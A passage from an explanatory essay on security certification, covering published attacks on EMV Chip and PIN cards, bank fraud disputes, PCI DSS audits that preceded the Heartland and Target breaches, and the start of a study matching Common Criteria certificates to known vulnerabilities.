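The reviewers of voting machines demonstrated attacks but did not check whether anyone had used them in an election. For bank cards, there is also evidence from actual use, because customers complain when money disappears and banks record every payment. Researchers at Cambridge have helped customers who deny making a payment, and several of the flaws they found are directly relevant to such disputes.

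EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the worldwide standard for chip cards. There are now about 12.8 billion EMV cards, according to Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments*. Britain adopted the standard early, under the name "Chip and PIN". It was introduced there in 2003–2005 and became mandatory in 2006, according to Murdoch (2010), in *Chip & PIN 5 years on*. The chip was meant to stop criminals from copying cards, and the PIN to stop thieves from using stolen ones.

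### A payment, step by step

When a customer puts a card into a shop's terminal, the payment has three stages:

1. *Card authentication.* The terminal reads the card number, expiry date and other details, along with a digital signature showing that a bank issued them. The cheapest cards hold a fixed signature, which a criminal can copy. Better cards produce a new signature each time.
2. *Cardholder verification.* The customer types the PIN. In British shops the terminal usually passes it to the card, which compares it with a stored copy and answers yes or no. A cash machine instead encrypts the PIN and sends it to the bank, and the card takes no part.
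3. *Transaction authorisation.* The terminal gives the card the amount, the date, a list of any checks that failed and a fresh "unpredictable number". From these and a secret key that it shares with the bank, the card calculates an authentication code. The terminal forwards the code to the bank, which recalculates it, looks for signs of fraud and replies. The card then issues a final certificate for the payment.

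The terminal cannot check the card's authentication code because it does not have the key. The bank can check the code, but it does not receive the messages the card and terminal exchanged when the customer typed the PIN. The card's confirmation that the PIN is correct is not authenticated, so a device placed between the card and terminal can forge it.

### Terminals and a paperclip

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used British terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Both terminals protected the banks' own keys fairly well. But British banks had issued the cheapest type of card, which cannot decrypt anything, so terminals sent it the PIN unencrypted. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the card's magnetic-strip data. Anyone who tapped the connection between card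 and terminal could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it to withdraw cash abroad.

The Ingenico terminal had a compartment at the back for add-on cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment wall to reach the data line. The tamper sensors did not react, and the cover hid the tap from customers. On the Dione terminal, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

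Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or a PIN-stealing bug was detectable, took over ten hours to insert, or cost over $25,000. Neither terminal met any of them. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico terminal after a "Common Criteria evaluation". The Protection Profile for that evaluation required the terminal to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping device.

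### "Evaluated" but not certified

The researchers sent their findings to the manufacturers, Visa, APACS and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then ran the national Common Criteria scheme. They asked for the evaluation reports and asked whether anyone would withdraw the approvals.

GCHQ replied that products certified under the scheme must have a public report, but that the Ingenico terminal had only been "evaluated". APACS had approved it based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. No national body had checked the laboratory's work on this terminal, and GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated" as long as nobody claimed certification. Even specialists can confuse the two terms, as Patel does in listing the terminal as certified.

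APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service. It also would not revoke its approval, according to Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. APACS said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports, that tampering was harder than the researchers described, and that criminals had simpler methods. Verifone, which had acquired Dione's business, referred the questions to others, while Ingenico and Visa did not answer them.

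The laboratories missed this flaw even though resistance to tapping was an explicit requirement. But the requirement may have been impossible to meet. Drimer and colleagues describe a thin circuit that a criminal could slide into the card slot to read the data without disturbing any sensor. They had not built one, but they doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent the attack. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal its paying customers submitted.

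No terminal evaluation covered the banks' choice of cards. An industry insider told the researchers that each part of a similar product met or exceeded normal practice, but nobody had told the designers how their part fitted into the overall security.

### Paying without the PIN

A thief who steals a card without learning the PIN should not be able to use it in a shop. In 2010 Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, including Mike Bond, put a device between card and terminal that let a thief do so. *Chip and PIN is Broken* describes the attack. The thief types any four digits, and the device keeps them from the card and signals to the terminal that the PIN was correct. The card never receives a PIN, so it proceeds as though the customer were going to sign.

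The bank could not detect the contradiction from the data it relied on. The terminal's list of checks records only failures, so it looks the same whether the customer entered a correct PIN or was never asked for one. The card keeps its own record of whether it checked a PIN, protected by the authentication code, but the terminal cannot read this record because each bank may use its own format. The bank can read it, but also needs a reliable record of whether the terminal registered a successful PIN check. British rules already required terminals to send that information, and the researchers could not tell whether it was lost on the way or the banks ignored it.

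Researchers carried out the attack with a $189 circuit board, an $8 card reader, a laptop and a fake card with wires running from it. It worked on cards from every major British bank, and the terminal printed "Verified by PIN" on the receipt. The attack does not work at cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself.

To confirm the flaw, the researchers had to establish 14 facts about the system. Most were scattered through the EMV manuals, one was in a Visa specification, and they could learn three only by experiment. Schneier (2010), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*, quotes a blog post by Ross Anderson, who blamed specifications that never listed the checks a bank must make. Hundreds of banks therefore got the checks wrong independently and gained "false assurance" from the common standard. The standard itself had a gap, because a bank could follow all of it and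 still accept a payment that exploited the flaw.

A formal model of EMV published soon afterwards did not reveal the flaw either. *The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020) reports that the model simplified the terminal so that the card always expected a PIN. The attack depended on behaviour that the model left out, as with the proofs of WPA2.

### Forty modified cards

Some in the industry called the no-PIN attack theoretical, arguing that a thief could hardly bring a laptop and a bundle of wires to a till. The researchers replied that criminals could easily shrink the equipment.

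In May 2011, French banks noticed that about a dozen cards stolen in France some months earlier were being used to buy goods in Belgium. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined one of the forgeries for the French courts and described it in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (2015). Somebody had cut the chip out of a stolen card, soldered it to a second, programmable chip, and fitted both into the plastic of another stolen card. X-rays revealed the wiring. Measurements of the chips' power use showed that when a terminal sent a request to check a PIN, the second chip replied without passing the request on to the stolen chip.

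In slides on the case, Ferradi puts the damage at 40 modified cards, 7,000 transactions and a net loss below €600,000. That is an average of 175 payments per card and at most about €86 per payment. These figures counter one of the industry's objections, that owners cancel stolen cards too soon for a thief to profit. They also suggest that the attack remained small in scale. By comparison, UK losses from card, cheque and online-banking fraud together came to £411 million that year.

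### Numbers that a thief could predict

In June 2011 somebody withdrew money from a cash machine in Palma, Majorca, and HSBC charged it to a Maltese customer, Mr Gambin. He denied making the withdrawals, and the bank refused a refund. Unusually, it also handed over detailed logs. Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012), in *Chip and Skim*, began with an oddity in them. Three successive "unpredictable numbers", recorded about 35 seconds apart, were

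F1241354  
F1244328  
F1247348

Only the last four digits change, and they rise by nearly the same amount each time. The machine was using a counter.

The unpredictable number is supposed to prove that the card is responding at the time of the transaction. But the card has no clock, and will calculate an authentication code for whatever date and number the terminal gives it. A criminal who can predict a particular cash machine's numbers can therefore collect the codes in advance. The victim pays in a shop with a rigged terminal, which records the PIN and collects extra codes from the card while the customer waits. It can collect more than a hundred in thirty seconds. The criminal loads the codes onto another card and uses it at the cash machine when the machine generates one of the predicted numbers. The bank's logs look the same as if the real card had been there. The Register (2012) quotes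 Bond as saying that the attacker can "as good as clone the chip". The group called this a pre-play attack.

Terminals with such counters had passed EMV's conformance testing. The relevant test ran four transactions and required only that their numbers differ, when it should have required that nobody could predict the next number. A counter always passes this test, while a perfect random generator fails about once in 700 million attempts because two of its numbers happen to match.

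The researchers collected numbers from 22 cash machines and five shop terminals. In 11 of the cash machines, five of each number's 32 bits were always zero. This is a sign of poor design, but the other 27 bits still allow more than 100 million possibilities, and the researchers did not find a way to predict them for most of these machines. The survey therefore does not show that half of all cash machines were open to attack.

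Bond and colleagues later described a version of the attack that works even when the terminal's numbers are perfectly random. Because the terminal chooses the number but the bank relies on it, malicious software in the terminal, or a device on the line to the bank, can replace the real number with the one the criminal used when collecting the code. Industry insiders told the researchers that malware was probably involved in the Gambin case too, so the log that led to the discovery may not be an example of the simpler attack.

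In both versions, the criminal must choose the country, date and amount in advance, and a bank can shorten the period in which stolen codes work by rejecting any older than the card's latest genuine payment.

### Contactless cards

Basin and colleagues at ETH Zurich took a more systematic approach. They modelled EMV in Tamarin, the program that other researchers used on WPA2, and treated the card, terminal and bank as separate parties. Earlier models had merged the terminal and bank, so the modelled terminal could perform checks that a real one cannot. Of the 40 configurations, eight did not apply, and nine of the other 32 met every security requirement.

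The most serious failure was in Visa's contactless protocol. A phone that has already checked its owner's fingerprint or face can signal to the terminal that no PIN is needed, but the protocol did not protect that signal from alteration. The researchers held one phone next to a Visa card and another at the terminal, and changed two bits in the data the phones relayed. They paid about $190 in a staffed shop without a PIN, and to the cashier it looked like an ordinary phone payment.

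Tamarin proved that Mastercard's most common type of contactless transaction was secure. The next year, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021), in *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, made terminals treat a Mastercard as a Visa card and then used the Visa attack, in one case for a payment of more than $400. Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo (2023), in *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, instead made one of the terminal's checks on the card fail early. The terminal then ignored later failures of the same kind, so they could delete the card's request for a PIN. This worked for payments of up to 500 Swiss francs. Their earlier model had been too simple to include this attack, but a slight change to the model revealed it.

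### The customer as suspect

The liability shift gave banks a financial reason to adopt EMV. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the merchant bore the loss on a disputed payment if the customer had signed, but the customer bore it if the record showed that a PIN was used. Banks told customers who complained that the terminal had read their chip and accepted their PIN, so they must have been negligent.

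That argument holds only if the record is right about the PIN, a thief could have learned the PIN only through the customer's carelessness, and the real card was present. The no-PIN attack, the tapped terminals and the pre-play attack each show that one of these conditions can fail. Some people do write down their PINs, and some lie, so these attacks do not prove that any particular customer was telling the truth.

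The best-known British case is *Job v Halifax* (2009), in which Alain Job sued his bank over cash withdrawals he denied making, and lost. The bank had destroyed its logs although it knew of the dispute, contrary to Visa's guidelines. A civil court has to decide only which account is more likely. According to Bond and colleagues, the judge concluded that somebody had probably used Job's own card and not a clone, but warned that a future court might be less tolerant of missing logs. Drimer and Murdoch had already shown in 2007 that a criminal could relay a real card's responses from a rigged terminal to a fake card elsewhere, without cloning the chip, but this works only while the victim is using the card. The Cambridge group first demonstrated the pre-play attack, which avoids that limit, in 2012. The no-PIN attack could not explain the withdrawals because they were made at cash machines.

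The law has since become clearer. The European Payment Services Directive requires banks to prove their case and to refund customers who were neither dishonest nor negligent. Under the British regulations that implemented it from November 2009, a record of the card's use was not necessarily enough to prove that the customer had authorised a payment or been grossly negligent. The 2017 regulations that replaced them also required a bank that alleged fraud or gross negligence to give the customer supporting evidence.

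Practice was slower to change. Bond and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles such disputes without a court, routinely ignored the rule on burden of proof and ruled for banks that had destroyed evidence. Bond and colleagues were not neutral, since they had helped many of the customers. But a June 2009 survey by the consumer group Which? found that one in five fraud victims was left out of pocket, and the British Crime Survey for 2008–09 found that 44% had not recovered all their money, though neither figure shows how many of these people had been careless.

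### The industry's case

Defenders of Chip and PIN judge it by total losses, not by whether a laboratory can break it. Fraud on lost and stolen cards fell after its introduction, and some in the industry maintain that the system has saved more than it cost, though they gave Murdoch and colleagues no figures. The Cambridge papers reproduce yearly totals for the UK, which include cheque and online-banking fraud as well as card fraud:

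| Year | Losses (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 563.1 |
| 2005 | 503.0 |
| 2006 | 491.2 |
| 2007 | 591.4 |
| 2008 | 704.3 |
| 2009 | 529.6 |
| 2010 | 441.4 |
| 2011 | 410.6 |
| 2012 | 463.0 |
| 2013 | 518.9 |

Both sides can find support in the fraud figures. Losses fell while chip cards were being introduced, then rose to a peak in 2008 as criminals turned to internet and telephone purchases, which the chip does not protect, and to magnetic-strip copies used abroad. Bond and colleagues attribute the later fall to better fraud detection, fewer cash machines that accepted the magnetic strip, and harsher treatment of customers who complained. The totals are not adjusted for growth in card use and exclude losses that banks refused to refund, and nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without chips.

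The industry also argued that the attacks were hard to carry out. APACS called the number of compromised terminals minimal and said banks detected such frauds quickly. Yet Shell had stopped using chip terminals at its British petrol stations for some months in 2006 after criminals tampered with them, and two prosecutions under way in 2008 involved alleged thefts of eight-figure sums through rigged terminals. Even Hofmeier and colleagues, who criticise EMV, call the no-PIN attack impractical because the wired equipment is hard to hide. The French gang managed to hide it inside a card, but each card required skilled work.

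A stronger argument is that the protocol is only one layer of security. Banks also run their own fraud detection, and may reasonably accept some fraudulent payments to avoid turning away good customers, who might take their business elsewhere. This argument is sound as long as the bank bears the cost of the fraud. If it passes that cost to customers, it has less reason to reduce fraud.

Some of the flaws led to repairs. British banks began issuing cards with stronger authentication in 2009, and changed the chip's copy of the magnetic strip so that it can no longer be used to make a perfect clone. By 2020, Basin and colleagues found that the original no-PIN attack was possible only on old cards. They also could not reproduce a flaw from 2014 that let some British Visa cards make foreign-currency payments without a PIN. EMVCo, the card companies' standards body, revised its specification in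 April 2012 to require truly unpredictable numbers and announced stricter tests. Almost two years after reporting that criminals could replace the number on its way to the bank, the researchers knew of no action on the problem.

### What the logs can show

In a dispute, the useful evidence is the data that the card itself produced and protected with its secret key. A receipt or a summary on the bank's screen may only repeat what the terminal recorded, which could be wrong.

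| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the card check a PIN? | The card's own record, with a valid authentication code | The customer's bank |
| Was the card present when the bank replied? | The final certificate, with the card's note that it verified the reply | The customer's bank |
| Could somebody have predicted the terminal's number? | A series of numbers from the same terminal | The terminal's operator, or its bank |
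| Who typed the PIN? | Nothing in the payment data | Nobody |

The customer normally has none of this. Murdoch and colleagues asked for the card's record on behalf of several customers, and banks almost always refused. Many banks kept logs for only about 120 days, and told customers to destroy the disputed card or destroyed it themselves. In one case, a customer's card was stolen on holiday and the bank insisted that the thief had used the PIN. The customer obtained the merchant's copies of the receipts, which happened to include the terminal's coded results. The code showed that the merchant had accepted a signature, and the customer got a refund.

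Disputes like this can expose a flaw that certification missed, as the Palma log did, but they can't establish how often criminals use it. The researchers hear mainly from customers whose banks have turned them down. The banks have the complete data, but they classed a disputed payment with a recorded PIN as the customer's negligence or attempted fraud, so a successful no-PIN attack would not have appeared in their fraud statistics. Bond and colleagues proposed making any bank that destroys the evidence automatically pay the disputed sum and the costs, which would at least give banks a reason to keep the evidence.

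## Card-data breaches at companies that had passed their audits

A criminal who tampers with a payment terminal steals card data one customer at a time, while one who breaks into the network of a large retailer, or of a processor that passes payments between shops and banks, can steal data from tens of millions of cards. PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, is meant to prevent this, but some of the largest known thefts hit companies that had passed their yearly assessment weeks or months earlier.

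### The yearly assessment

The first version of PCI DSS dates from December 2004. Two years later five card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. According to Kaplan's *Change of heart*, the standard had 12 main requirements and more than 200 detailed ones, on topics such as firewalls, encryption, access control and security testing. The Council approves assessors, but each card company enforces the rules itself.

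A large business hires an approved firm, known as a Qualified Security Assessor. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff, checks a sample of sites and devices, and writes a Report on Compliance. For one report discussed below, the assessors interviewed 18 employees and reviewed 17 documents. If a business has a good reason for not meeting a requirement as written, the assessor can accept a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control.

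At least once a quarter, an approved scanning company also uses an automated tool to check the business's systems for weaknesses. The business has the final say on which systems are scanned, and under the rules it is responsible if thieves get in through one it left out. Researchers have since tested how many weaknesses these scans miss.

Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, wrote in its 2015 report, quoted by Digital Transactions, that passing an assessment proves only that a company could "demonstrate compliance at that moment" for the sample the assessor checked. Jennifer Fischer of Visa told Kaplan that an assessor "may or may not identify everything" in the standard.

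### CardSystems and Heartland

CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor in Atlanta, passed an assessment in June 2004 under the Visa rules that preceded PCI DSS. The assessor, Savvis, found that it had "implemented sufficient security solutions", according to Hunton's *Liability for Data Security Auditors*. In May 2005 CardSystems discovered a breach that exposed up to 40 million cards. According to American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances*, Merrick Bank, which had relied on the assessment, later alleged that CardSystems had inadequate firewalls, kept data improperly and failed to encrypt it. The bank said all three were obvious violations of Visa's rules. If the bank was right, Savvis missed flaws within the scope of its assessment.

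The breach at Heartland Payment Systems, in New Jersey, is better documented. The company handled roughly 100 million card numbers a month for 250,000 merchants. Its network had one part for office work and a protected part for payments. In late December 2007, intruders entered the office network through a web form on a payroll application. The form was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for other information, such as a name, and the program carries them out. The code was about eight years old. Neither yearly audits nor Heartland's own monitoring had found the flaw, according to Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*.

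Heartland noticed the intrusion within two days and thought it had dealt with the problem, but some of the malware survived. According to its chief executive, Robert Carr, in Infosecurity Magazine's *QSA system is broken, says Heartland CEO*, the company hired an assessor early in 2008 to try to break in, and the test found nothing. On 30 April 2008 Trustwave, a security company in Chicago, declared Heartland compliant. About two weeks later the intruders reached the payment network and began copying card data as it passed through. Visa alerted Heartland to suspicious fraud in October, and Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Counts of the stolen card records range from 88 million to nearly 130 million.

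The thieves exploited three weaknesses. Visa later concluded that two of them, the flawed payroll application and the connections between the two networks, had violated the standard. The third was that card data crossed Heartland's internal network unencrypted. Carr (2009) told a Senate committee in *Statement of Robert Carr* that industry rules did not require encryption there. Thieves had already exploited this gap in the standard by taking data in transit from Hannaford Brothers, a supermarket chain that announced its breach several weeks before Trustwave finished its report on Heartland.

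It is harder to say whether Trustwave should have noticed the first two. Its scans in August and September 2007 left out the payroll application because the office network supposedly had no link to the payment network. But Trustwave mentioned remote access to the payment network in its 2008 report, and an expert for Heartland's insurers later argued that this link put the office network within the scope of the assessment. However, an internal Trustwave email indicates that Heartland had told the assessors only about a weakness in the application, not that somebody had already exploited it. The assessors would probably have looked much harder if they had known.

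In a 2014 investigation by the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*, Carr said that Trustwave's report certifying Heartland was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked one of the company's data centres. Trustwave declined to comment. Carr had his own reputation to protect, but he did not blame the breach on the omission and doubted that even a correct assessment would have prevented it.

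### Target

Trustwave also assessed the American retailer Target, which passed in September 2013. By Christmas, Target had lost the details of 40 million payment cards, along with names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million customers. The fullest public reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some of the steps it describes are conjecture.

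The thieves started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the breach, they sent Fazio emails carrying malicious software and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on a free security program that did not monitor its computers continuously. The rest took about a month:

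1. On 12 November the thieves entered Target's network, probably through the billing system.
2. Between 15 and 28 November they tried out their software on a small number of tills. By 30 November it was on most of them. It copied card data from a till's memory in the moment before the till sent the data on for processing.
3. On 30 November they installed a second program on a Target server to move the stolen data out. FireEye, Target's intrusion-detection system, raised an alarm. Target's antivirus software had also flagged the server.
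4. On 2 December data began to leave the network, and over two weeks the thieves collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia. FireEye raised further alarms when they updated their software. Target's staff did not act on them, and had not allowed FireEye to delete such programs automatically.
5. On 12 December the US Justice Department told Target about the breach. Target removed most of the software on 15 December and went public on 19 December, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs broke the story.

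Nobody has explained publicly how the thieves got from a billing system to Target's tills. One theory is that they used a default account in a program for managing computers. The alarm had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff acknowledge that Target's employees may have thought it was false if the system often raised alarms.

| What went wrong | Did the standard cover it? | Could an assessor have seen it in September? |
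|---|---|---|
| The contractor apparently needed only a password | In part: payment networks required a second login step, but the billing system was not formally part of one | Only by treating the billing system as connected to the tills |
| A route led from there to the tills | Yes, under the rules on firewalls | Yes, if it already existed |
| A default account was left active (suspected) | Yes | Yes, if it already existed |
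| New software ran on the tills unnoticed | Yes: businesses had to monitor critical system files | The assessor could have tested the monitoring |
| Card data was unencrypted in the tills' memory | No | It was normal practice |
| Staff did not act on alarms | Yes, under monitoring and incident response | No, the alarms came later |
| Data left for outside servers | Yes, under the rules on firewalls | The assessor could have checked the firewall settings |

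The standard covered most of what went wrong, so gaps in its requirements weren't the main cause of the breach. But the public evidence doesn't show which rules Target was already breaking in September. If the route to the tills existed then, Trustwave missed it. If somebody opened it in October, the assessment may have been correct. The alarms that nobody acted on came after the assessment.

### "No compromised entity"

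In March 2009, two months after Heartland announced its breach, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, told a Visa conference that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" with PCI DSS when it was breached (CU Times, 2009). She added that the Heartland breach would not have happened if the company had stayed vigilant about compliance, according to Computerworld. Visa had just removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies.

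Visa based the claim on forensic reviews of past breaches, in a written statement that the blogger Dissent (2009) reproduced in *Pointer* that same month. The statement also set a stricter test by referring to "full compliance", since a company that broke a single rule would then count as noncompliant.

Investigators' data supports the claim, within limits. In 2017 Verizon announced that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant when breached. Breached companies also did worse than others on 10 of the 12 main requirements.

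Rich Mogull, a security consultant, objected, telling Kaplan, "They go in and investigate afterward, and they always find something wrong." When thieves break into a company that passed its audit, investigators look again and find a violation, and the card companies conclude that it was not compliant after all. If that always happens, no breach can count against the standard. Target warned investors before the investigation ended that it expected to be found noncompliant, because investigators almost always find a violation after a breach.

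The industry replies that compliance is a continuous duty. Robert McCullen, Trustwave's chief executive, pointed out that assessors are "not there after we leave". Bob Russo, who ran the Council, quoted an adviser who liked to say that he was always one control change away from breaking the rules. Russo also challenged Heartland to name the requirement that had failed it, and said it had not done so. (Carr did soon name one in public, the missing duty to encrypt data in transit.)

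The reply has some force, because the thieves had used the violations that Visa found at Heartland to get in. Also, according to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, the company may now waive penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of noncompliance before or during the breach. So the claim could in principle be proved false. But Visa decides whether it has been, and a lot of money depends on the decision. After the Heartland breach, Visa calculated that it was owed $138 million and settled for $60 million.

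Even if the claim is true, it is a defense only of the standard. CardSystems, Heartland and Target had all passed an assessment in the year before they were breached. If they were breaking the rules by the time of the breach, a bank or customer could not have learned that from their assessment reports.

### How many companies would pass a second look?

Whether the industry's claim means anything depends on how often investigators would find violations at companies that nobody had breached. Suppose the standard has 250 requirements, and that a careful company meets each one on 99 days out of 100, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them on a given day is

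0.99^250 = 0.08

An investigator who checked everything on that day would therefore find a violation at about 92% of such companies, breached or not.

Real failures are not independent. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) covers interim assessments, which companies undergo some months before the official one. Nearly all of those companies had passed before. In 2023 they failed 4.5% of the controls on average. If failures were independent, the chance of passing all 250 would be 0.955^250, or about 1 in 100,000. In fact 14.3% had every control in place. Evidently some companies get almost everything right while others break many rules at once. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates how rare full compliance is, but about 86% of the companies still had at least one violation in 2023.

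The rate has varied widely. The last column below shows the probability that ten companies picked at random from a given year's assessments would all be noncompliant.

| Year | Fully compliant at interim assessment | Chance that ten out of ten are noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 46% |
| 2013 | 11.1% | 31% |
| 2014 | 20% | 11% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 0.03% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 21% |

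eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reports that few companies were compliant in 2013, the year of the Target breach, so finding ten breached companies noncompliant that year would have been unremarkable. By 2016 compliance was more common, and the same result would have been strong evidence that breached companies differed from others. Verizon's claim covers breaches from many years, so its weight depends on when they happened.

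The rates come from Verizon's own customers, who are not a random sample of businesses. Verizon suggests that companies did badly in 2023 partly because they were busy preparing for a new version of the standard. But it had found the same pattern years earlier, when only 29% of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after passing (Violino, 2015).

The table probably understates the problem, too, because the two groups did not get the same scrutiny. An interim assessor checks samples, while a forensic investigator may spend weeks on a network, has better tools, and knows that somebody got in. Even with that knowledge, the investigators at Heartland needed six weeks to find the cause. The finding that breached companies did worse on 10 of 12 requirements is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, since some of the difference may come from the closer scrutiny.

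To settle the matter, researchers could pair each breached company with a similar one that had not been breached, and send investigators to both with the same time, tools and access to records. Ideally the investigators would not know which company had been breached, though that would be difficult to arrange. They would also have to leave out violations that the thieves caused, such as malicious software on a till, which is a sign of the breach as well as a failure to keep such software out.

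If investigators found violations about equally often at companies with and without breaches, "no compromised entity was compliant" would not be evidence that compliance protects companies, because almost no company would be compliant. If the companies without breaches had clearly fewer violations, especially of the kinds that thieves had exploited elsewhere, there would be good reason to think that compliance helps.

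### Trustwave's record

The *Star Tribune* found at least six companies besides Target that were breached after a clean review from Trustwave. One was RBS WorldPay, which passed in July 2008. About three months later, criminals used its data to take more than $9.4 million from cash machines around the world in 12 hours. The company's general counsel said the assessment "might have been a little less than stellar".

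A former Trustwave assessor, speaking anonymously, said he completed about one assessment a week and routinely saw errors in reports. He said an employee on $100,000 a year could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 in bonuses by producing as many reports as possible. Other people in the industry told the newspaper that Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling more profitable security services later. Businesses choose and pay their PCI assessors, so a fast and lenient assessor may well attract customers. As of 2026, businesses also choose and pay the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports.

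These accounts give reason to suspect poor work, but the list of breaches adds little evidence of it. Trustwave had done thousands of audits, most with no known trouble afterwards. As the largest firm in the business, it would have had more breached clients than its rivals even if its work was no worse. A fair comparison would need each assessor's full client list, and Visa and Mastercard kept the lists of merchant clients secret.

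The Council began checking assessors' work in November 2008. It asks them for redacted copies of their reports and gives those who score badly between 30 and 180 days to improve. By the time of Kaplan's article, at least four firms had been through this process. Russo said then that no forensic investigation had traced a breach to an assessor's negligence. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forensic investigation is meant to establish how thieves got in, not whether an assessor should have noticed the vulnerability a year earlier.

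### Suing the assessor

Breached companies can rarely recover their losses from an assessor, because the contract usually limits the assessor's liability. Carr said that Heartland's contract with Trustwave prohibited it from suing, but other companies have tried suing their assessors.

Merrick Bank sued Savvis over the CardSystems report to recover about $16 million it had paid out after the breach. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) called it one of the first known cases of its kind. Merrick had never hired Savvis, so a lawyer told The Green Sheet that the difficult question was whether an assessor owes a duty of care to an outsider who relies on its report.

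Two banks sued Target and Trustwave in March 2014. They alleged that Trustwave monitored Target's network around the clock and had reported no vulnerabilities after scanning it on 20 September 2013 (Kerner, *Trustwave Sued in Target Breach*, 2014). Both banks dropped the case within days (eWeek, *Banks Drop Class-Action Suit Against Target, Trustwave*, 2014), so no court examined the allegations. A federal judge dismissed another suit against Trustwave, over a breach at South Carolina's tax department, because the taxpayer who brought it had not shown that her data had been stolen.

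Insurers have more money at stake and have got further in suing assessors. After a breach at Euronet, a card processor that Trustwave had assessed, Euronet's insurer argued that an inspection report carries an implied promise that it is accurate. A Delaware court rejected this argument but allowed some other claims to continue, according to JD Supra's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA. v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc*. The thieves found about two million readable card numbers because a software supplier had failed to switch on encryption.

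Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave in June 2018 for the $30 million they had paid. In a parallel case in Delaware, the court threw out the negligence and similar claims in 2019 because they came too late, which left only the question of whether Trustwave had promised to cover such losses. In March 2024 the judge refused to decide that without a trial because the two sides still disagreed about whether Trustwave had done its work with proper care. By then Trustwave had discarded its working papers from 2008. The judge did not hold this against the company, but it will be harder to establish what the assessors checked without those papers.

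The same ruling shows why assessors face so little liability. One of Heartland's contracts limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received, which the insurers put at $80,000. The judge held that this limit is enforceable if it applies. An assessor that had to cover its clients' breaches would need to charge like an insurance company or risk bankruptcy after a single mistake. The limit is reasonable as contract law, but it means an assessor who wrongly passes a company stands to lose far less than those who rely on the report. No reported ruling in these cases held an assessor liable for a breach.

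### What newer versions changed

Version 3.0 of the standard came out in November 2013, the month the thieves entered Target's network, and put more emphasis on continuous monitoring. Version 3.2, from 2016, added requirements for closer scrutiny of service providers and for multifactor login, which Fazio's account apparently lacked.

Version 4.0, released in March 2022, made bigger changes. It replaced the old version two years later, and its last new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. With added guidance, the document grew from 139 pages to 360. To address lapses between assessments, several rules now require evidence that a company can quickly detect and repair a control that has stopped working. Businesses must also keep track of the scripts running on their payment pages, because thieves increasingly steal card numbers as customers type them in. A small revision, 4.0.1, replaced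 version 4.0 at the end of 2024.

In 2024, Verizon thought it was too early to tell whether the new version of the card-security standard would help companies stay compliant. Its figures end with 2023, so they cover only the old version. That year, companies did worst at keeping up the requirement to test their own security regularly, which only 47.6% had fully in place.

Some older problems remain. According to Verizon's report, version 4.0 requires encryption when card data crosses open, public networks, which would not have covered the internal traffic that thieves copied at Heartland. The standard also does not explicitly require measuring how strong a control is. Verizon adds that the verdict still depends largely on the assessor's opinion and how far they are willing to probe.

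## Vulnerability counts across all certified products

Infineon's chips, Juniper's firewalls and Target's audit are well known because something went wrong. Because of this selection bias, such cases can't show how often certification fails. They would all be failures whether evaluators miss a serious flaw in one product out of two or in one out of ten thousand. To estimate the failure rate, researchers need a list of certified products compiled without regard to what happened to them later. The Common Criteria has one because every national scheme must publish the products it certifies.

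### Matching certificates to known flaws

The Masaryk University centre that found ROCA built a program, sec-certs, that downloads this list and its documents every week. Janovsky and colleagues used it to match 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of known flaws. Each entry in the catalogue has product records attached that name the vendor, product and version affected. The program accepted a record as a match for a certified product if:

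1. the vendor was the same;
2. the main version numbers agreed (a certified version 5.1.2 could match a record for 5.1, since a flaw in one probably affects the other);
3. the names were nearly identical, judged by how many characters one would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other.

It then assigned every flaw listed for that record to the certified product.

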